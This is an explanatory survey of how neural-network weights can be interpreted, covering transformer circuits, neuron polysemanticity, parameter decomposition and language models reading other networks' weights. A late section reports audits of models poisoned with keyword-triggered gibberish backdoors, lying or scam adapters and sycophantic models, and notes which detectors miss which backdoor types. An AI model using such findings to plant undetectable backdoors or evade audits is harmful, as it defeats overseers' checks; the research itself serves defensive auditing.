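Reordering the units leaves a network's output unchanged in any layer of ordinary units, and a layer of 3,072 units has more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. Rescaling preserves the output exactly with ReLU but not with GELU, a smoother function common in language models. Han and colleagues describe a version of rescaling for networks with batch normalisation, a step that divides out the scale of a unit's input. They also note that adding the same constant to all of a network's output scores does not change the probabilities that softmax calculates from them. Therefore, only the differences between output biases matter.

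Comparing two trained networks weight by weight is pointless until their units are matched, and Han and colleagues describe algorithms for matching them. Some quantities don't need matching or rescaling. In the table, the unit that subtracts has incoming weights in the ratio 1 to −1 in every network, and the product of its incoming weight from x₁ and its outgoing weight is always 1. The readings that work best use ratios and products like these.

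### First-layer filters

First-layer units are the easiest to read because their weights apply directly to the input. In a typical image model, each unit has a small grid of weights, called a filter, which the network slides across the picture. The grid has the same layout as a patch of pixels, so an analyst can draw it as a small image.

Suppose a filter has the weights (1, 0, −1) for three neighbouring pixels. The weighted sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness, such as (5, 5, 5), and 8 on (9, 5, 1). The filter detects edges where the picture gets darker from left to right. One can work this out from the weights without running the network. Neither symmetry interferes, since reordering only changes the filter's place in the list and rescaling only changes its contrast.

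Trained image models learn such filters. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A deeper filter can't be drawn the same way, because its weights multiply the outputs of other filters. A unit that detects curves, for instance, may combine edge detectors, and its weights make sense only to someone who knows which edge each detector responds to.

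The same approach works for electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. A first-layer filter with one weight per electrode can be drawn as a map of the head. If a filter instead has one weight per time point, the weights show which rhythm it responds to most. With 100 measurements per second, a filter that repeats the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) completes a cycle every four measurements, so it responds most to a rhythm of 25 cycles per second.

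A map of the weights across the head is easy to misread because a large weight may only cancel noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' linear models. Finding where the signal comes from requires the covariance of the recordings, which the network doesn't store.

### Products of weight matrices in transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream because every layer reads the list and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately, using units like those in the two-unit example.

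An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the current token's list r into a query, and the key matrix W_K turns an earlier token's list r′ into a key. The score that decides how much the current token attends to the earlier one is the dot product of the two:

score = (W_Q r) · (W_K r′) = rᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) r′

Neither W_Q nor W_K means much alone, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same attention scores. For example, multiplying W_Q by ten and dividing W_K by ten leaves every score unchanged, and so does applying the same rotation to all queries and keys. Neither change affects the product W_Qᵀ W_K. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) follow Elhage and colleagues (2021) in treating this product as a single matrix, called the query-key circuit.

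Suppose the residual stream holds just two numbers, r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is 1 if the token is a form of "to be" and r₂ is 1 if the token is "it". A head with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 2) gives the score 2·r₁·r′₂, so the token "is" attends to an earlier "it". This is the product function again, with one feature from each token. The weights W_Q = (4, 0) and W_K = (0, 0.5) give the same score.

The other two matrices determine what the head copies from a token it attends to. The value matrix W_V reads from the earlier token, and the output matrix W_O writes to the current one. Their product W_O W_V, the output-value circuit, therefore maps the earlier token's vector to what the head adds to the current token's vector.

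The example was easy to read only because r₁ and r₂ had labels, which the numbers in a real transformer's residual stream lack. Near the input, the embedding table helps because it is also a stored parameter and gives the starting list for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the query-key circuit by this table on both sides produces a score for every pair of tokens from the weights alone. In later layers, the lists also contain what earlier layers have added, and identifying those additions usually requires running the model on text.

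Two further complications affect even the first attention layer. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so there is a separate product for every distance between tokens. The scores also pass through a softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, so a high score for "it" leads to little attention if another token scores higher.

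### A network that adds by rotation

In one of the best-known readings of a whole algorithm, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition. In modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed number, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network's algorithm uses trigonometry. Barez and colleagues list this work among the early mechanistic studies of toy models.

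For a clock with p numbers, choose a frequency w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. With k = 1, this places each number at its position on the clock face.
2. Combine them into the position of the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c the score
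 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b on the clock. For 9 + 5 with k = 1, the angles 270° and 150° add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could make one of them score highest. Adding the score for a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap, so the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.

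Weights and activations provide different evidence for an algorithm like this. The embedding table holds a list of numbers for each value of a. An analyst can test the table for waves in a with a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into frequencies, and can test the weights that lead to the output scores for waves in c in the same way. Neither test requires running the network.

Step 2 is harder because the network has to compute products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb) using attention and ReLU units that have no built-in multiplication. As with the multiplying networks described earlier, someone could in principle do the algebra, but it is easier to record the activations and check whether they follow the predicted waves. This can be done for every input, since the twelve-hour clock has only 144 pairs.

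A network may contain waves that it doesn't use, so a stronger check than finding them is to remove frequencies from its internal signals. If the reading is right, removing the predicted frequencies should ruin the network's answers, and removing everything else should leave them nearly intact. Unlike this task, language has no complete list of inputs, and nobody knows the right formula for it in advance, so this case is more encouraging about small networks with a mathematical task than about chatbots.

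### Do neurons have one meaning each?

To read the deeper weights of a language model, an analyst needs to know what the units at both ends of a weight stand for. Most of the debate is about neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers.

For several years, researchers commonly thought that neurons were poor units of analysis. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the language model Claude, cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

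Two neurons can hold three features this way if the features point in directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit with input weights (1, 0) gets 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only the second or only the third is. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the network can tell the features apart as long as they rarely occur together. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, so a weight attached to it has no single meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which trained probing classifiers on small sets of neurons, found clear cases of both superposition and single-meaning neurons in language models.

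If superposition is common, researchers have to translate a network's units into features before they can read its weights. Many have therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, a car detector that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses the supposedly hidden combination.

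In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that goes both positive and negative has two poles. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to gradual growth. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

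The estimate depends on how closely one examines weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The retraining experiment seems more persuasive than the percentage. In the original Inception v1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata rates 99 to 100% of them as easy in a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced the mixtures, the mixtures should have remained. However, this evidence comes from one image model, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

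Other evidence from 2026 supports a similar conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested short written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. A judge model that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

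They also found that the model needs few of its neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the parts of the network they tested raised the loss by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The first model's result was therefore not typical. The number of neurons also matters more than the share for following a computation.

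In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start from a neuron's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream. The stored weights therefore determine the direction a neuron can write, but the model must be run to see when the neuron fires, how strongly and with which sign.

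Looking at a neuron's effect on the output can show what its seemingly unrelated activations have in common. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

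A neuron that contributes only one concept at once can still have more than one meaning. It might contribute one concept in legal texts and another in recipes, and a weight attached to it would then need two readings. The older account and the newer findings also differ partly in what they measure. Collecting everything that makes a neuron fire turns up more mixtures of concepts than looking only at strong activations or their effects. Strong activations matter most for predicting what a model does, and the case for interpreting individual neurons at those activations is now good. All of these studies had to run the model, so even a neuron with a single meaning isn't labeled in the weights.

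### Readable neurons, misleading connections

Even if every neuron had one known meaning, the connections between neurons could still be misleading, because neurons in different layers interact through the residual stream, which is much narrower than the layers. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 3,072 neurons in each of its four MLP layers but only 768 numbers per token in the residual stream, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap.

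Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that compression occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much noise.

The direct connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is the dot product of what the first writes and what the second reads:

virtual weight = (output weights of the earlier neuron) · (input weights of the later neuron)

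The virtual weight between two features is also a product of stored weights, and anyone with the parameter file can calculate it. But in the example with three features 120° apart, the virtual weight between any two different features is −0.5, although the task does not connect them. This weight is a side effect of fitting three directions into two dimensions.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls a connection between two components an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such a weight can be large even when the two components are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of the virtual weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

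Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and tried to separate interference from real circuits by scoring each virtual weight on how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. Both scores depend on data. The weights alone don't show whether a connection between "cat" and "carburettor" ever matters to the model's output. The weights between neurons may therefore not be readable, even if the neurons themselves are clean.

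### Training with few connections

One response is to train networks with fewer connections to read. Weight-sparse training, which OpenAI applied to transformers in 2025, forces most weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues class both this approach and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks as interpretability by design.

In a model with a residual stream of 768 numbers, each MLP neuron has 768 weights in and 768 out. If only 1% of these 1,536 weights were non-zero, about 15 would remain, few enough for a person to check one by one. Zeros also remove some of the ambiguity in attention heads, because an arbitrary rotation of the queries and keys would turn most of the zeros into other numbers. The query and key dimensions can still be reordered or rescaled without losing the zeros.

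The drawback is that this method requires training a new network. A sparse network can show how a network might do a task, but a hospital or company that wants to understand the dense model it already uses would have to assume that both do the task the same way. Researchers also still need to use activations to label the remaining units.

### Splitting the parameters into components

Parameter decomposition rewrites a trained network's weight matrices as sums of simpler matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Any matrix can be split this way in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the network needs only a few subcomponents to process each input.

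Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two subcomponents:

- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

If the input is (1, 1), A outputs (4, 4) and B outputs (0, 0). If the input is (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (2, −2). If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, this split is ideal because each input needs only one piece. But if the inputs were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), separating the columns of the matrix would be better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best decomposition depends on the data. Parameter decomposition therefore relies on activations from the start, even though it describes parameters.

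Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the current version, VPD, in May 2026. Two predecessors from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, had dealt mainly with toy models. VPD trains the subcomponents to be simple and to add up to the original weights. Each input should need only a few of them, and the rest should be safe to remove.

The last condition is stricter than it sounds. For each token, a second network assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then replaces each weight matrix with a weighted sum

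W′ = m₁·(subcomponent 1) + m₂·(subcomponent 2) + …, where each m lies between g and 1

and requires the model's output to stay almost the same for any permitted choice of m. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

Without this rule, a decomposition could contain a separate component for every text in the dataset and mark only that component as important for that text. It would reproduce the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the earlier stochastic method tried random ones. VPD also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

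The model in the study has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial models. The decomposition of its 24 weight matrices had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 of these mattered for a given token. The number in use hardly changed when the room for subcomponents varied from half to four times the standard amount, which suggests that it depends more on the network than on the settings. By contrast, the activation-based methods in the comparison kept splitting features further as they got more room.

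Using only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's loss on new text from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition did worse in tests with harmful combinations of subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching for such a combination, the outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure. After 320 steps, they diverged by 40, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is deleted. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they say their decomposition is less robust than they would like.

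In one example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.59. Six subcomponents are enough to reproduce this prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and others recognise a verb that a pronoun may follow. With these six alone, the probability rises to 0.90, but a harmful combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents reduces it to less than 0.0005. With 150 subcomponents, such a combination reduces it only to 0.44, but this larger set has no simple explanation, and they don't attempt to explain all of it. They suspect that much of the published work on circuits has the same weakness, because it tests only whether a small set of parts suffices.

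The decomposition also makes the query-key circuit easier to read. In one attention layer, it produced 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. Most subcomponents spread over all six heads, so an analyst who studies one head at a time would see only fragments. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated each pair's strength at each distance almost entirely from the weights. They needed one statistic from data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, to tell whether a pair raises or lowers attention.

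They used these strengths to identify a pair that makes tokens attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Another pair links forms of "to be" to an earlier "it". Running the model on text showed that this pair often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

Editing the weights is another way to check a reading of them, since a correct reading should let researchers predict what an edit does. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, and changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

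No one yet knows whether parameter decomposition can work at the scale of commercial models. Meanwhile, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into components, has shifted over the past year to concentrate on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes monitoring what a model computes internally but doesn't write down, and investigating why models have misbehaved. Both mainly involve looking at activations.

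## What weights reveal when the network is never run

Nearly all the readings of neural networks described so far combined the weights with recorded activations. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported a stricter test in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They printed the weights of four small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which game each network had learned to play. Astra could neither run the networks nor write code, but it named the right game for all four.

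Takehi and colleagues use "weight-space programming" to mean a language model reading, repairing or writing another network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. Only the reading is parameter inspection. Forbidding the language model to run the network tests how much it can work out from the weights without trying examples. The restriction removes no information, because the weights and the architecture determine the output for every input.

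### Which experiments allowed code or running the network

The report contains several experiments with different rules. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, sorted them by what Astra could do, and the table below follows that list. Copying heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and a sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user suggests.

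| Astra's task | Parameters | Code? | Network run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network whose car gets stuck | 171,664 | No | No, but Astra saw one recorded failure | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Find a text model's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | Correct for all 3 models |
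| Spot the sycophantic model in a pair | 270 million | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Yes, up to 50 batches | Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The mathematics result attracted the most attention but is the least informative about reading weights. The small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction in the activations associated with repetition, and edited the weights to counteract it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit is equivalent to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction.

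Running the network also allows trial and error. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra access to Python and a budget of 50 requests to run the same Qwen model. Three separate searches produced different edits, which raised the model's mathematics score by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points.

A ban on running the network is hard to enforce when code is allowed. A cap on computation doesn't work, because legitimate analysis of a weight matrix can take more arithmetic than a forward pass, which is one run of the network on an input. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) therefore traces the arithmetic that an AI system performs on the weights and flags sequences that amount to a forward pass. The benchmark has ten weight-reading tasks under this rule, such as finding copying heads or working out what extra training taught a model. GPT-6.1-sol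 scored 0.93 out of 1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. These scores are lower bounds, because flagged attempts count as zero until a person reviews them.

### Why the first layer gives away the game

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London started a replication the day after the report appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed the four game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, again without tools. Each model named the game correctly in all 12 runs, three per network. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement, so the answers did depend on the weights.

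Without a shuffled-weights control, a weaker model can look better than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it did about as well on shuffled weights (4 of 14). It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported a success with a much smaller open model. Goworek and colleagues found that this model was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights, so it was getting some information from the weights, but unreliably.

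The design of the networks explains much of the success. Each network receives a board of 10 by 10 squares with five channels, which mark the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 units in the first layer. The weights on these connections make up 16,000 of the 17,253 parameters, and the prompt lists which square and channel each input stands for.

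Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn these numbers into pictures. For each input, the code computes the overall size of its 32 weights,

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and draws the results as a heatmap of the board, one for each channel. In the agent channel for Breakout, the paddle appears as a row along the bottom. Pac-Man's heatmap shows the corridors of the maze. Many people who know these games could name them from the pictures.

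The pictures are this clear because of how gradient descent works. For a weight in the first layer,

slope of the loss = (error signal at the unit) × (value of the input)

The Breakout paddle never leaves the bottom row, so the agent inputs for all other squares are always 0. The slopes for the weights on those inputs are therefore 0, and training leaves these weights at their small random starting values. As a result, the heatmap roughly shows where objects appeared during training.

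The heatmap doesn't show how the network responds to those inputs. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the output layer would make the network give its highest scores to the moves it used to score lowest, but the heatmap would stay the same.

In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the colour values of a picture as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's width. Astra had to recover the layout without drawing anything, and it correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. Astra may be unusually good at this kind of task, but the experiment didn't involve weights, so it only suggests how Astra might read them.

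### New games

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than the layout by training networks on three games that were not in the original report. The first was Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In the second, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. In the third, the player stays on the middle row and shoots up or down.

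In all three runs, Astra recovered the layout of the nine mole holes and identified the game as Whac-A-Mole. For an earlier network that had used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six.

It mostly failed to work out the rules. It thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the action that hits moles. In the asteroid game, it never noticed that the spaceship fires the bullets, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. It did better in one run of the shooting game, where it reasoned that a player who never leaves the middle row must use "up" and "down" for something other than moving, and concluded with 64% confidence that these actions fire at targets. In the other two runs, it took the targets for things to catch.

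Some of the missing rules may not be in the weights. A game-playing network maps a board to an action, and training doesn't require it to store how that action changes the board. Running the network would show that it outputs "do nothing" near a mole, but only running the game would show the mole getting hit.

### Recognising a familiar task

The game networks came with labelled squares, which gave a clue. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed this clue by training networks to play Atari games from the console's memory, a list of 128 bytes with no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It recognised Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout four times out of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

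For Pong and Breakout, Claude found the bytes with the largest first-layer weights, then recalled from published lists what each byte stores, such as the ball's horizontal position. Kundu counts the first step as reading weights and the second as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the bytes that stood out, but didn't recall a list that matched them.

Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude called all ten untrained. One clue is the range of the weights. By default, PyTorch, a common software library, gives a unit with n inputs random starting weights between −1/√n and 1/√n. With eight inputs, the starting weights all lie between about −0.35 and 0.35, so larger weights suggest training.

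Claude was much worse at saying what a trained network had learned. Kundu gave networks for four simple control tasks the same shape by adding unused inputs and outputs. In 47 of 56 runs, Claude named a familiar benchmark with that shape. In the test's second version, it was right all seven times that it mentioned unused inputs and wrong all 21 times that it didn't. The weights of an unused input never receive a gradient, so they show the same trace as those of an empty square on the game board.

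The same thing happened with three small text models, where Claude could use Python but not run the networks. It found the main copying head in all 15 runs by multiplying weight matrices. But it answered "English" in all 15, although two of the three models had learned Python code and romanised Japanese.

### Permuting the labels

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a control that separates the structure in the weights from the meaning a reader gives it. The test used an image classifier with about 125,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's standard class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Without tools or class names, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the dataset and the split between the two groups.

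Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was just as accurate once the labels were renumbered to match. Claude found the group at its new positions, which it could only have done by reading the weights. But it named the classes as if they were still in the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

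A network doesn't store the names of its classes. Someone who traced an output back through the layers to patterns of pixels might recognise wheels or fur, whatever the order of the outputs. Claude's mistake indicates that it relied on the remembered order instead. This was a single run without a calculator, and Ahmed accepts that perhaps nobody could follow 125,000 weights by hand, so the result doesn't establish what the weights contain.

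Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. One classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude concluded with 70% confidence that it recognised animals. Claude correctly linked a "dark green" feature to one output, but called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

Claude's arithmetic on the stored numbers was often good. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after three updates. The network's batch normalisation layers store a running average of each unit's variance, which starts at 1. Each update multiplies the average by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the current variance. If the current variance is small, the average after three updates is about 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, which is close to the stored values.

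### Networks that a language model wrote

Language models can read some networks completely, but language models also wrote those networks. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write all 20,486 weights of a Breakout network in a single reply, without tools or training. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate the network into a Python program. Both models could analyse the weights with code and had the game's rules and source code, but they were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game.

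Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also described the same mechanism, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Both models wrote programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation even when given no information about the game.

This network is unusually easy to read because only 815 of its weights are non-zero and it uses only 6 of its 32 first-layer units. Its non-zero weights have a median size of 10 and reach 1,000. In a Breakout network trained in the ordinary way, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08.

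Large weights turn units into switches. Kundu gives an example from a game in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Claude wrote a unit that computes tanh(1000·v), where v is the car's velocity and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The unit outputs almost exactly 1 at a velocity of 0.01 and almost exactly −1 at −0.01, so its output shows whether the car is moving right or left. With a weight of 1 instead of 1,000, the outputs would be about 0.01 and −0.01, and the effect of this small difference would depend on the other units.

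The success therefore shows that a language model can recover a program from weights that encode one. It is weak evidence about trained networks, which seldom come from a program. For example, there is no short set of rules for recognizing handwritten digits, and the digit classifiers Astra wrote averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

### Looking for harmful behaviour

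If weights alone could reveal harmful behaviour, an auditor could find it without knowing which input triggers it. Goworek and colleagues tested whether they can, using language models of 190 million parameters. They poisoned some with training examples that make the model write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears in the input. Astra received the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as text files, and could read the files but not run code.

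They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two adapters were harmless, one explaining everything as if to a child and the other gloomy and reluctant to help. Two were malicious, one always lying and the other running a scam. In a further test, one adapter in each pair had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a keyword triggers. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by tossing a coin, if the runs are independent:

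| Astra had to pick out | Correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| A malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| The same, with more reasoning | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra never found a keyword or described the harmful behaviour, even when it picked the right model. It suspected the model poisoned throughout training because some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in that model but looked untouched in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish in the poisoned examples.

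The 10 out of 10 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every run compared the same two models, which had been trained separately and differed in many ways. When the poisoned model was a copy of the clean one with some extra training, the result was no longer clearly better than guessing. The 32 tests of malicious adapters similarly reused the same four adapters.

The evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy can be detected from weights. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model in all four attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in all six in Kundu's replication. Both could use Python but not run the models. However, Kundu trained different pairs of models and gave Claude their shared vocabulary and embedding table. This let Claude calculate how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "B", which helps identify a model that repeats the user's suggested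 answer. It is unclear whether Astra had the same information.

Kundu's six runs also covered only three pairs of models, and the two runs on each pair gave the same answer, so the chance of guessing all three pairs correctly is one in eight. None of the attention heads that Claude named from the weights attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Claude could look at attention patterns, which requires running the models, it again picked the right model in all six runs, and every head it named did attend much more to the suggestion.

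These tests used general-purpose language models, but Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model specifically to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They first trained it to predict a network's output from the weights and an input. The model could not learn to do a whole block of the calculation in one pass. It reached 99% accuracy when it handled one weight matrix at a time and ordinary code did the steps in between, but this is closer to running the network than to reading it.

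For auditing, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle to answer questions about harmless faults, such as whether a network has units that never activate. They then tested it on networks with backdoors, although its training included no backdoored networks. Its suspicion scores had an AUC of 0.93 for standard backdoors (0.5 is chance) and 0.81 across four types of backdoor, including some designed to avoid detection. A simple statistical test of certain weight matrices did slightly better on standard backdoors but no better than chance on two of the other types.

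An oracle that started from the version trained to predict outputs did worse, with an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.81. Kabra and colleagues explain that the audit questions concern statistics of the weights, so answering them doesn't require calculating what the network does. The oracle detects signs that tend to accompany backdoors and, like Astra, doesn't identify the trigger.

At the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors, the detector also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 out of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones, so an auditor would still have to examine more than 200 networks by other means.

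## Computing an input that the model responds to most strongly

First-layer weights can reveal the layout of a game board, but deeper weights rarely show what a unit responds to. Activation maximisation instead runs the network and adjusts an input until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

For image models, researchers usually call the result a feature visualisation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) prefers such images to verbal labels because words lose detail. For example, the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1) has several floppy-ear detectors, which respond to ears of different droopiness, length and surroundings. The label "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

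### Climbing towards a high output

Training adjusts the parameters for fixed inputs, whereas activation maximisation adjusts the input for fixed parameters. For a class, Montavon and colleagues give the objective

maximise log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(class | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the class, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared input features, and λ sets the strength of this length penalty. The penalty takes the place of the earlier restriction to inputs of length one. The search uses gradient ascent:

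1. Start from zero or from random noise.
2. Compute the slope of the objective with respect to each input feature.
3. Update the input, x ← x + η × slopes, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the objective stops rising.

To study an internal unit, the analyst replaces log p(class | x) in the objective with the unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the technique to Erhan and colleagues (2009) and notes that the objective generally has several peaks, so the search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

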